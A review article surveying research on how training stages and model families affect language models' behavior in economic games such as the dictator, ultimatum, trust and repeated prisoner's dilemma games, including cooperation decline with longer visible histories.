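# How alignment training and model family shape the strategic behavior of language models

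## The games, the training stages and how behavior is measured

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in large collections of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In recent years, economists and computer scientists have tested these models with experiments that behavioral economists first designed for people. Researchers give a model the rules of a game, have it play against a person, a fixed program or another model, and record how often it shares, cooperates, forgives or attacks. The results matter in practice because companies now let models buy, sell and negotiate for customers.

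Models behave very differently in these experiments. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave the same set of games to 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Such a gap could come from the text a model learned from, the training that followed, the developer, the particular release or the wording of the instructions. Much of the research is about whether training a model to be helpful and harmless also makes it prosocial, meaning willing to give up some of its own payoff to benefit others. One game cannot settle this, so researchers look for a strategic disposition, which is a tendency in how a model treats other players that holds across runs, wordings and games. They also look for default behavior, which is what a model does when its instructions leave open how to treat others.

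### The games and what people do in them

The dictator game is the simplest of the games. One player receives 10 dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps all 10 dollars, but Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the starting amount.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a split of the 10 dollars, say 6 and 4. Both players receive their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses. Economists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what a self-interested player would do at the last decision, then use that result to work out the decision before it. The responder moves last, and a self-interested responder accepts any positive amount because even 1 dollar is better than nothing.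 A self-interested proposer who foresees this offers the smallest sum the rules allow.

People don't play this way. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Most recipients refuse offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a study of ultimatum and dictator experiments. An offer of 40% may therefore reflect generosity or a careful guess at what the other player will accept. The dictator game helps separate the two because the recipient cannot refuse.

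In the trust game, an investor holds 10 dollars and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Backward induction again leaves both players without the gain, because the trustee would keep everything and the investor therefore sends nothing. Affonso, citing earlier work on human subjects, reports that investors send about 50% on average and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those averages, the investor sends 5 dollars and the trustee receives 15 and returns a little over 5.50, so the investor roughly breaks even.

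The prisoner's dilemma takes away the order of moves. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's standard version the points are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Yet both players would get more if both cooperated. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and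 S for cooperating against a defector. A second condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that mutual cooperation also gives the pair the highest total payoff.

Studies of language models often set their results against a human cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot dilemmas, and Affonso does the same. The figure needs some care. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, gathered 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that cooperation varies with the payoffs. Her regression for one-shot games, which Gächter and colleagues reprint, reads:

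cooperation rate = 0.370 − 0.255 × (P − S)/P + 0.003 × (T − R)/T + 0.291 × (R − P)/R

The 0.370 is the constant, the predicted rate for a hypothetical game in which all three fractions are zero. It is not an average over experiments, so if the familiar 37% comes from this equation, it is a poor benchmark. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equation predicts about 31%. Gächter and colleagues refitted it to the 36 games that meet both conditions above, and their version predicts about 26%. Both fits are loose, and the better one explains only about a third of the variation. In one of Gächter and colleagues' own games, where defecting against a cooperator earned only 1.2 points more than the 10.8 earned by cooperating, 65% of participants cooperated. A model that cooperates 40% of the time could therefore be more or less cooperative than people, depending on the payoffs.

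Researchers also disagree about why people fail to cooperate. Mengel, writing for LSE, blames the fear of being exploited more than greed. Gächter and colleagues varied the two incentives separately and found that the temptation to exploit others lowered cooperation, while the risk of being exploited had no significant effect.

Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can now reward or punish what the other did earlier. If both players know that round 10 is the last, backward induction removes this effect. Neither can be punished for defecting in round 10, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and so on back to the first round. People do not reason all the way back, and according to Affonso 10 to 20% of them typically still cooperate in the final round. When the end is uncertain, players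 have no known last round to reason back from. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore told models that another round would follow with 99% probability, and stopped recording after 200 rounds without announcing it.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In one of Liu and colleagues' versions, three players each hold 1 point and either keep it or put it in a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.8 and divides it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.6 to every player, including those who gave nothing. Each player ends with 1.8 points if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone contributor ends with 0.6 while the other two have 1.6. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes ends with 0.4 points less than if they had kept their point, so a purely self-interested player would keep it. In experiments of this type, people contribute an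 average of 37.7% of what they hold, according to a figure Affonso cites.

Liu and colleagues also used a three-player trust game and five games that come up less often. The rules of these games are easiest to understand from examples.

| Game | Choice | Example payoffs in points | Self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation dilemma | Each of three players may pay 0.6 to give 0.6 to each of the others | All donate: 2.6 each. None donate: 2.0 each. One holdout among donors: 3.2 | Never donate |
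| Common-pool resource | Each of three players extracts 1 unit or 1.5 | All hold back: 3.30 each. All extract more: 2.70 each | Extract more |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Anyone may pay 1.5 so that all three receive 4 | Volunteer nets 2.5, the others 4. No volunteer: 0 each | Volunteer only if nobody else will |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs two of three players, or take a safe 3 | Success: 3.6 for those who joined. Failure: 0 for them | Join if enough others will |
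| Traveler's dilemma | Each of two players claims an amount from 2 to 9 | Equal claims pay in full. Otherwise the lower claimant gets that claim plus 1.7, the higher gets the lower claim minus 1.7 | Undercut, down to 2 |

For games with two options, the usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model takes the action that helps the group or partner. A higher rate does not always mean a better outcome. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough, so if all three players volunteer, two of them lower their own payoffs without helping the group.

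### From base model to reasoning model

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its training text includes game theory textbooks, novels, forum arguments and transcripts of experiments. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Preference training follows and moves the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the scoring model and trains directly on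 the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In a third form, constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model does much of the judging by comparing answers with a written list of principles.

Reasoning training is more recent and produces reasoning models. The model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the answer passes a check, such as whether a mathematics solution is correct or whether code runs.

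Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade on several separate rewards in sequence and released checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points in training. Liu and colleagues tested seven of them. The first two are the base model and the model after SFT. The third came after RLHF with a learned model of human preferences, and the fourth after training that rewarded following explicit constraints on the answer. The last three came after training that rewarded correct mathematics, then programs that pass tests, then software repairs that resemble a reference solution. None of these rewards depended on how the model treated another player, and the same is true of standard post-training in general, so any change these stages cause in how a model plays games is a side effect.

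Training could plausibly produce such side effects. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that human raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so preference training pulls a model towards conduct people endorse. Mathematical training could pull the other way, since a model that gets better at solving problems may also get better at working out that defection has a higher payoff. These arguments don't establish the size of the effect, or even its direction in a given game.

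To measure the effect of each training stage, researchers compare checkpoints within a lineage, meaning the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions that descend from one another. Liu and colleagues assembled seven lineages, with 21 checkpoints in all. The models are small, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and anyone can download them. Developers of the best-known commercial models don't provide this access to their checkpoints. Affonso, for example, could compare finished products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not the training stages behind each one. Evidence about particular stages therefore comes mostly from models well below the frontier, while studies of the strongest models mostly can't separate the effects of different stages.

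In this literature, an "aligned" model is one that has been through preference training or a similar reward-based stage, whatever its values. Four of the seven aligned checkpoints in Liu and colleagues' set came from DPO and two from RLHF. The seventh, DeepSeekMath, came from reinforcement learning on mathematics, which has little to do with being kind or harmless. A lineage can also involve more than one developer. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu models on Meta's Llama, and Nvidia built Nemotron-Cascade on a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

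### Sampling a choice and reading a probability

The most direct way to measure behavior is to present the game to the model, let it write an answer, usually with some reasoning, and use a program to extract the choice. Models pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation once and defection the next time. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. Liu and colleagues drew 20 answers per payoff setting for one-shot games at a temperature of 0.7. Affonso used a temperature of 1.0.

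The other method reads the choice before the model writes anything. Before each word a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and for many models researchers can see these numbers. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt in the middle of a structured answer, at the point where the decision had to come, and compared the probabilities of the possible decision words:

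probability of accepting = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The formula yields 0.60. It also yields 0.60 if the two words get 0.06 and 0.04, but then 90% of the probability is on other words and the result means very little. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped any comparison in which either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the decision words.

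Reading probabilities is exact, because one pass through the model gives the whole distribution with no sampling noise. But it measures the choice before the model has written any reasoning, so it is a poor fit for reasoning models, whose choice may depend on pages of earlier text. Sampled answers and raw probabilities can give different rates for the same model, and neither rate is wrong, because they describe different conditions of use.

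Playing a game is also a different task from predicting a player. A model that plays makes its own choices, and the researcher counts how often it cooperates. A model that predicts gets a record of a game between others, and the researcher compares its probabilities with what the human participant did. The model's fidelity is how closely the two match. A model that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma plays consistently but predicts people very poorly. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about a model that plays the Nash equilibrium, since people systematically depart from equilibrium. Studies that use models as stand-ins for human subjects depend on fidelity, but high fidelity doesn't show whether the model itself would share.

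### The trouble with base models

With a base model, playing a game is hard to distinguish from predicting text. The model has no role as an assistant and no standing instruction to act in its own interest. Given the rules of a game and an unfinished answer, it continues the text, and the most likely continuation may be what would appear in a textbook or forum post, or what an experimental subject would answer. Any claim that post-training raised or lowered cooperation depends on a comparison with such a model.

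The first obstacle to comparing aligned and base models is prompt format. Aligned models are designed for conversations with markers for each speaker, while base models work best with plain text to complete. If each model gets the format that suits it, the two differ in prompt as well as training. Shapira and colleagues therefore ran extra versions in which both models received plain text, or both received the conversational format, and their main result held. They also found that base models can be very sensitive to wording. Only 10 of 14 ways of wording the task gave usable data, and when ordinary language replaced the structured answer format, base models put almost no probability on the decision words.

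Even a base model that answers in the right form may not be responding to the game. In a public goods game, Liu and colleagues varied the return on each contributed point from 0.8 down to 0.4, which triples what a player loses by contributing each point. The base model behind the Zephyr lineage contributed 47.9%, 47.9%, 48.8% and 47.9% of the time, about as often as if it had flipped a coin. With two options, a rate near 50% may reflect indifference rather than a moderate tendency to cooperate.

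Cooperation rates near 100% can be hard to interpret. The SmolLM2 base model contributed at least 99.8% of the time at every return, and cooperated in more than 99% of decisions in the other four games where all players face the same two options. But in the traveler's dilemma, where two players do well together by claiming high amounts, the same checkpoint claimed close to the lowest amount possible. A general tendency to help the partner would not explain both results, but a tendency to pick the first option listed would, if the cooperative action and the lowest claim were both listed first.

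Some base models are more responsive. The OLMo-3 base model volunteered 83% of the time when the cost of volunteering was low and 30% when it was high, and two others cooperated less when they could see a longer history of play. Averages hide these differences. Mean contribution in the public goods game across the seven base checkpoints was between 57% and 60%, but individual models varied widely: three were near 99%, one near 48%, one near 37% and two at about 20% or below. When a fine-tuned model cooperates less than its base model, part of the drop may reflect the loss of a habit of favoring certain labels or positions rather than a loss of kindness.

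### Separating a disposition from noise

Some safeguards are easy to add. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letter pairs such as J and F or Q and X, drew a new pair for each trial, and shuffled the order of the options in every round. A model biased toward the letter J or the first option then has a cooperation rate near 50%, which suggests indifference rather than cooperation. Neutral letters also keep the model from reacting to the moral connotations of the word "defect".

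Varying the payoffs tests whether the model responds to the game at all. Liu and colleagues used 84 payoff settings across their seven games and measured how far cooperation fell as it required a larger sacrifice or became less useful. If cooperation doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because an unconditional altruist and a model that doesn't respond to the payoffs would both produce it. Telling them apart requires a second game with the helpful option in a different place.

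*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in dictator, ultimatum and public goods games and in a game about risk. Offering a fixed list of options instead of an open question significantly changed the models' answers in about half of the games. Giving the model a persona, such as an occupation, also shifted its preferences. The paper also reviewed twelve published experiments and found little common practice. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 1, and only four studies reported how many answers were invalid. If a model declines to play more often when it would otherwise have acted selfishly, a researcher who discards those invalid answers will overstate its kindness.

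Repeated games are also harder to interpret when copies of one model play each other, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, because changing the checkpoint changes the player, the opponents and the history they build up together. A small difference in willingness to forgive can grow over 200 rounds into a large difference in cooperation. To isolate the player's behavior, researchers hold the other side fixed. Affonso had models play simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies the opponent's last move. Liu and colleagues ran separate tests in which every checkpoint saw the same past record and made one decision.

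Repeated runs only partly deal with chance. Affonso's data contain 826,990 decisions, but the nine frontier models completed only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, and the study never tested alternative wordings at scale. The number of lineages limits Liu and colleagues' data. Differences between lineages account for about 91% of the variation in the gap between fine-tuned and base models in the public goods game, and differences between payoff settings account for the remaining 9%. Adding lineages would therefore improve the estimate of that gap far more than adding payoff settings, but few developers release the checkpoints needed.

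## Giving, fair offers and trust in one-shot games

A player in a one-round game has no reputation to protect and no later round in which a favor could be returned. Preference-trained models still give away a good deal of money in these games, often more than people do. This giving is well documented, and several researchers attribute it to the preference training, but very few studies have tested that explanation.

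### Ultimatum offers by six tuned models

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for totals of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In half of the prompts, the model divided the money on its own behalf, and in the other half it advised a user who had to make the proposal. The responder was either a person or another AI model. Each model received each of the 16 combinations dozens of times, always in a new conversation, and had to state how much each side would get and why. The prompts assigned no personality because the aim was to observe the models' default behavior. In separate prompts, the models named the lowest share they would accept as responders.

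| Model | Average share offered | Lowest share accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of play. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in Star Trek, a model offers as little as possible and accepts almost anything. In "human mode", it offers a near-even split and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half, which human proposers rarely do. The same model can switch modes when the sum or the players change, so the labels apply to individual answers.

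The larger Llama's mean offer of 44% is close to the roughly 40% that people offer, but its offers varied widely between settings. With AI models on both sides and $10 to divide, it offered roughly 92%, but when it advised a user, it recommended about 20%.

In the textbook solution, the size of the sum makes no difference, and it made none to GPT-5 mini's offers. Four of the other models offered a smaller share as the total grew. The small Llama's offers fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase, from a fitted 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000. Gemma offered a larger share as the total grew, because its advice to users became more generous.

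Most models offered more to a human responder than to a machine. The DeepSeek model offered humans 27 points more, the small Llama 13 more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 more each. Gemma offered humans 24 points less, and the larger Llama's offers did not differ significantly.

The larger Llama's offers were 72 points lower when the money belonged to a user, and three other models' offers were 5 to 13 points lower. This pattern would make sense if training had taught these models to look after the user and had given them no interests of their own to defend. General kindness towards strangers explains it less well, because the stranger receiving the offer is the same whoever owns the money.

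Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF "may over-correct for politeness" and so make models poor negotiators for firms that want to maximize profit. They offer two pieces of evidence, both weak. The first is the models' written explanations of their offers. In many of these, the models described rejection as the main danger and recommended giving up more of the money to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI model to be sure of getting something. Some answers wrongly called an altruistic split a Nash equilibrium, and others appealed to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although the game had only one round. Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced the offers. If they do, the offers came more from bad bargaining than from benevolence.

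Their second argument is that every model earned less than it could have. They compared the proposer's payoff with the best one available, assuming that people accept only offers of 25% or more. With $10 to divide, the best payoff is $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 forgoes a third of that, and one who offers $1 is refused and forgoes all of it. The measure therefore penalizes stingy offers even more than generous ones. GPT-5 mini does badly on it with human responders because it offers too little, which can hardly be explained by too much politeness.

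All six models in the experiment had also been through some kind of post-training, yet their average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%. RLHF could have made some of them give more, but to show that, we would need to know what the same models offered before RLHF.

### Generosity and the risk of refusal

An ultimatum offer can reflect both a wish to give and a wish to have the offer accepted, and the dictator game makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a player gives $3 out of $10 when the recipient has no say and offers $4.50 when the recipient can refuse. The player would give the first $3 even without the risk of refusal, and adds $1.50 to make acceptance more likely. A player who gives nothing as a dictator and offers $4 in the ultimatum game offers all of it to avoid refusal. A player with consistent aims should never offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, because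 the threat of refusal can only be a reason to offer more.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison for ten commercial models. They reused the instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in northeast India, where the sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. They added a sum of 200,000 rupees and told each model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each condition, or 3,000 times in all. The averages below weight the five sums equally.

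| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

Only the first five offered more when the other player could refuse. Nearly all of Opus 4.1's ultimatum offer was a precaution against refusal. (The paper's appendix lists Opus 4.5's identifier for this model and GPT-5's for GPT-5.1, so the exact versions are uncertain.) DeepSeek-R1 gave practically nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. In one of its longer answers, it wrote that people often reject offers below 20%, then settled on 5 rupees out of 20. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave substantial sums as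 dictators and offered more when the other player could refuse, as people tend to do.

The other five models' results are harder to explain. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to grasp the strategic difference between the games, but the wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. The 2011 experimenters had written their instructions to draw out low offers. The ultimatum version includes several sentences arguing that a responder who wants money will accept any positive amount, while the dictator version includes only a short remark that the lowest offer leaves the proposer with the most. A model that is easily swayed by an argument in its instructions would offer less in the ultimatum game for that reason alone. Under either explanation, GPT-4's 49% offer as a dictator is striking, because the prompt had just stated how to earn more. Human proposers who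 read similar instructions offered 19% on average, less than half of what proposers offer in ordinary ultimatum experiments.

Varying the responder's attitude can also help separate a commitment to equal shares from an effort to get the offer accepted. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports a small supplementary test in which Claude Opus 4.8 played a greedy proposer. The model still offered an even split to fair or greedy responders, but it kept 89 to 90% when the responder was selfless. If it were committed to equal shares, it would have offered the selfless responder half too, so the even splits look more like offers meant to secure acceptance.

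In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 of $100 as a dictator in all 100 runs, but as a responder it was willing to accept $1 in every run. People who dislike unequal outcomes give more and also pay to punish low offers. GPT-4o shared evenly but did not punish low offers, so its even split is not simply a copy of human fairness. The Llama and Qwen models in these experiments also accepted less than human players did, but the small Llama and Mistral in Araujo and Uhlig's study asked for large shares as responders.

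Trust games have the same ambiguity as ultimatum offers. An investor who sends $5 to a stranger may want to help the stranger or may expect to get more than $5 back, and one would need to know how much the investor gives in a dictator game to tell which. The trustee's decision is closer to a dictator game, since nobody can refuse what the trustee returns, but it also involves repaying a favor. Researchers have studied one-shot trust much less than giving, but Liu and colleagues included a trust game with 12 payoff settings in their comparison of training stages.

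### The argument from rater approval

The argument that preference training is the cause builds on Shapira and colleagues' point that raters approve of fair and cooperative answers. If a user asks how to divide money, raters tend to prefer advice to share over advice to keep everything, so the model learns to recommend sharing. It then applies the same habit to its own decisions when a researcher makes it a player.

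Each step is plausible, but the argument also needs two assumptions. Raters mostly judge explanations, code and advice, and seldom see a model divide money with a stranger, so the argument assumes that the habit spreads from how a model talks to what it chooses. It also assumes that the base model was less generous to begin with. That is far from obvious, because the text a base model learns from is full of praise for sharing and reports of experiments in which people split money evenly. Polachek and colleagues attribute generous offers to this text, while Araujo and Uhlig attribute them to RLHF. Both rely on the behavior of finished models, which cannot show which explanation is right.

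Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) come closer to a test in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought or donate to people in greater need. In these, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the other 13, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Later experiments also found a bias towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice.

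The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot had both biases and the other two did not. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Maier as saying the biases came from efforts to align the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior". 404 Media quotes the paper's similar warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

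This is good evidence that chatbot tuning can create an unintended, systematic tendency in moral choices, which supports the general idea behind the rater argument. But the comparison with the base model covered inaction and the answer "no", not altruism. The altruism finding comes from four tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning made Llama more altruistic. It also treats chatbot tuning as a single step, so it can't separate the effects of imitating example answers and preference training.

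In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tested four OpenAI models in the dictator game in December 2022. The most advanced, text-davinci-003, shared a median of 30% of its endowment, close to the human average. The three smaller models shared 1% or less. Because text-davinci-003 was also larger by several orders of magnitude, its greater generosity can't be attributed to better training alone.

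Johnson and Obradovich included a task with no second player, in which the model chose how much to take. text-davinci-003 took the maximum in 92% of trials, so it evidently could pursue a payoff and gave some of it up when there was a second player. The smaller models took the maximum in fewer than 20% of trials. One of them, text-ada-001, produced unintelligible answers 63% of the time, and when it did answer the dictator question, it nearly always gave one token, whatever the total. The prompt had asked for a number "between 1 and" the total. These models were probably repeating the first number they were given, so their low giving is not evidence of selfishness.

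*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) avoids the problem of size by comparing checkpoints from one lineage, OLMo-3, whose developers release them. It used moral scenarios instead of games and measured the probability the model assigned to each option. Preference optimization raised the probability of the option that benefited the model by 0.011, even when nothing was at stake. This is the opposite of what the rater argument predicts, though the shift is too small to matter much in practice, and choosing an advantageous act in a moral dilemma is not the same as keeping money in a dictator game.

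Few studies directly compare base models with their aligned versions, and most claims that RLHF makes models generous rest on aligned models alone. A proper test would give the same dictator and ultimatum prompts to a base model and to the fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints derived from it, in a format they can all follow. It would also have to test the prediction that mattered most in Araujo and Uhlig's data, by measuring whether preference training changes what a model gives away on its own account, what it gives away for a user, or both. Studies of models' internal features could also help. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares dictator prompts that differ only in whether they use the word "generous" or "selfish".

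### Wording, personas and money that nobody receives

A more basic objection is that models have no stable generosity to explain, because the result depends on how the researcher asks. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested this with eight models in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and repeated each ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit (including liters of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), one at a time. The eight system prompts ranged from an empty one to the long instructions companies had written for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

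Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. The long system prompts for DeepSeek and Grok made several models much more generous, but the one for Claude did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt gave amounts in "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sums grew, whereas people become less generous.

Across these conditions, most models stayed centered on an even split. When they deviated, they usually gave away more than half, whereas human dictators give about 28%. Qwen 2.5 7B was the main exception. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to half in every condition. The even split is therefore more robust than the objection suggests, at least for models that receive a plain question. However, the wording of the question may partly explain it. One template included the instruction to "decide how to distribute"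 the money, which already implies that some of it should go to the other player.

Personas weaken the pattern considerably. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families along with GPT-4o, and gave each simulated player a random age, income, occupation and personality type. The instructions also varied whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it. For most models, gifts clustered at nothing and half. Models from the same family differed widely, and larger ones were not consistently more or less generous.

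The effects of the personas were just as irregular. A higher household income increased giving in the Llama and Gemma models and reduced it in the Qwen and Phi models. Ma counted only trials in which the model had worked out the payoffs correctly, which kept 96% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% of those from Qwen2.5 7B, so the results for the weakest models come from a small and possibly unusual sample. Even so, models often gave nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to share. Taking on a human character seems to weaken whatever makes models split evenly as assistants.

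Polachek and colleagues found comparable effects from much smaller changes. All their prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating that request at the end raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 21, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Telling GPT-4 that it already owned 493 rupees cut its offers by 15 points, although a similar difference in wealth had no significant effect on the human participants.

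How generous a model looks also depends on the structure of the choice. In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so a player who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one split to another. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) used games in which the dictator chooses between two allocations whose totals can differ. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total. A generous disposition ought to appear in both kinds of game, but Llama 3 70B looked more selfish than the other models in these games and was among the models that often gave away more than half in Einwiller and colleagues' plain dictator game.

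Finally, a model has no use for the money, so it is unclear what it gives up by answering "50". Johnson and Obradovich tried to create a real incentive by promising to buy tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models, but nothing suggests that a model benefits from being used. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can only describe payments to a model. In their tests of consistent decision-making, mentioning a payment in the prompt made no substantial difference.

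This objection counts against calling the behavior altruism, but less against studying it, because a model that bargains for a customer divides money that somebody wants. Gifts of 80 or 90% are therefore not the main worry, since the larger Llama made them with its own imaginary money and became frugal when it advised a user. The even split in the plain dictator game looks most like a real default. It appears in models from several developers and persists through most neutral rewordings, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed close to it even when told that giving less would earn them more.

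## Cooperation in repeated games at each stage of training

Researchers have compared cooperation across training stages, which most studies of giving have not done. In *CoopShift*, Liu and colleagues found that SFT and aligned checkpoints cooperated less on average over many rounds than their base models, and that the drop was larger when the models could see more of the past rounds.

Each checkpoint played copies of itself for 200 rounds, five times at each payoff setting. Its prompt set the goal of a high long-run payoff, and it wrote a short rationale before each choice. The players could see up to the last 2 rounds in one set of runs and up to the last 40 in another. Each checkpoint also made one-shot decisions, with no mention of past or future rounds.

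### The memory curse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In theory, a longer record should help players cooperate, because it lets them punish earlier defections. The study tested seven released models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four games of up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible.

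With no visible history, six of the seven models contributed about 11% of the time or less in the public goods game, but with two visible rounds all seven contributed at least 43% of the time. As the history grew beyond two rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a decline the paper calls the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions with two visible rounds and in 21% with 80. Some of the 18 declines were small, such as Mistral's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game. The same model could also behave differently across games. Llama 3.3 70B always contributed in the public goods game with 80 rounds in view but cooperated only 7% of the time in the trust game.

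The likely cause is that old defections stay in the prompt. When players see only the last two rounds, a defection soon drops out and they can start again, but when they see 80, it remains for a long time and every retaliation adds another defection to the record. To check whether prompt length was the cause instead, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested. The researchers also had a copy of Gemma 3 12B that saw two rounds play a copy that saw 80. The first cooperated 38% of the time and the second 18%.

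Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every trust decision when it answered directly. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25% even without written reasoning, so written reasoning can't fully explain the decline.

Training can also make models more cooperative when they see many past rounds. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game that focused on future benefits. With 80 visible rounds, its contribution rate rose from 50% to almost 100%. Its cooperation in the trust game, which was not in the training data, rose from 35% to 100%. Liu and colleagues credit the forward-looking reasoning, but 98% of the chosen examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have just learned to pick the cooperative option. Either way, supervised fine-tuning doesn't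 have to make a model less cooperative in long games, and the effect depends on the examples.

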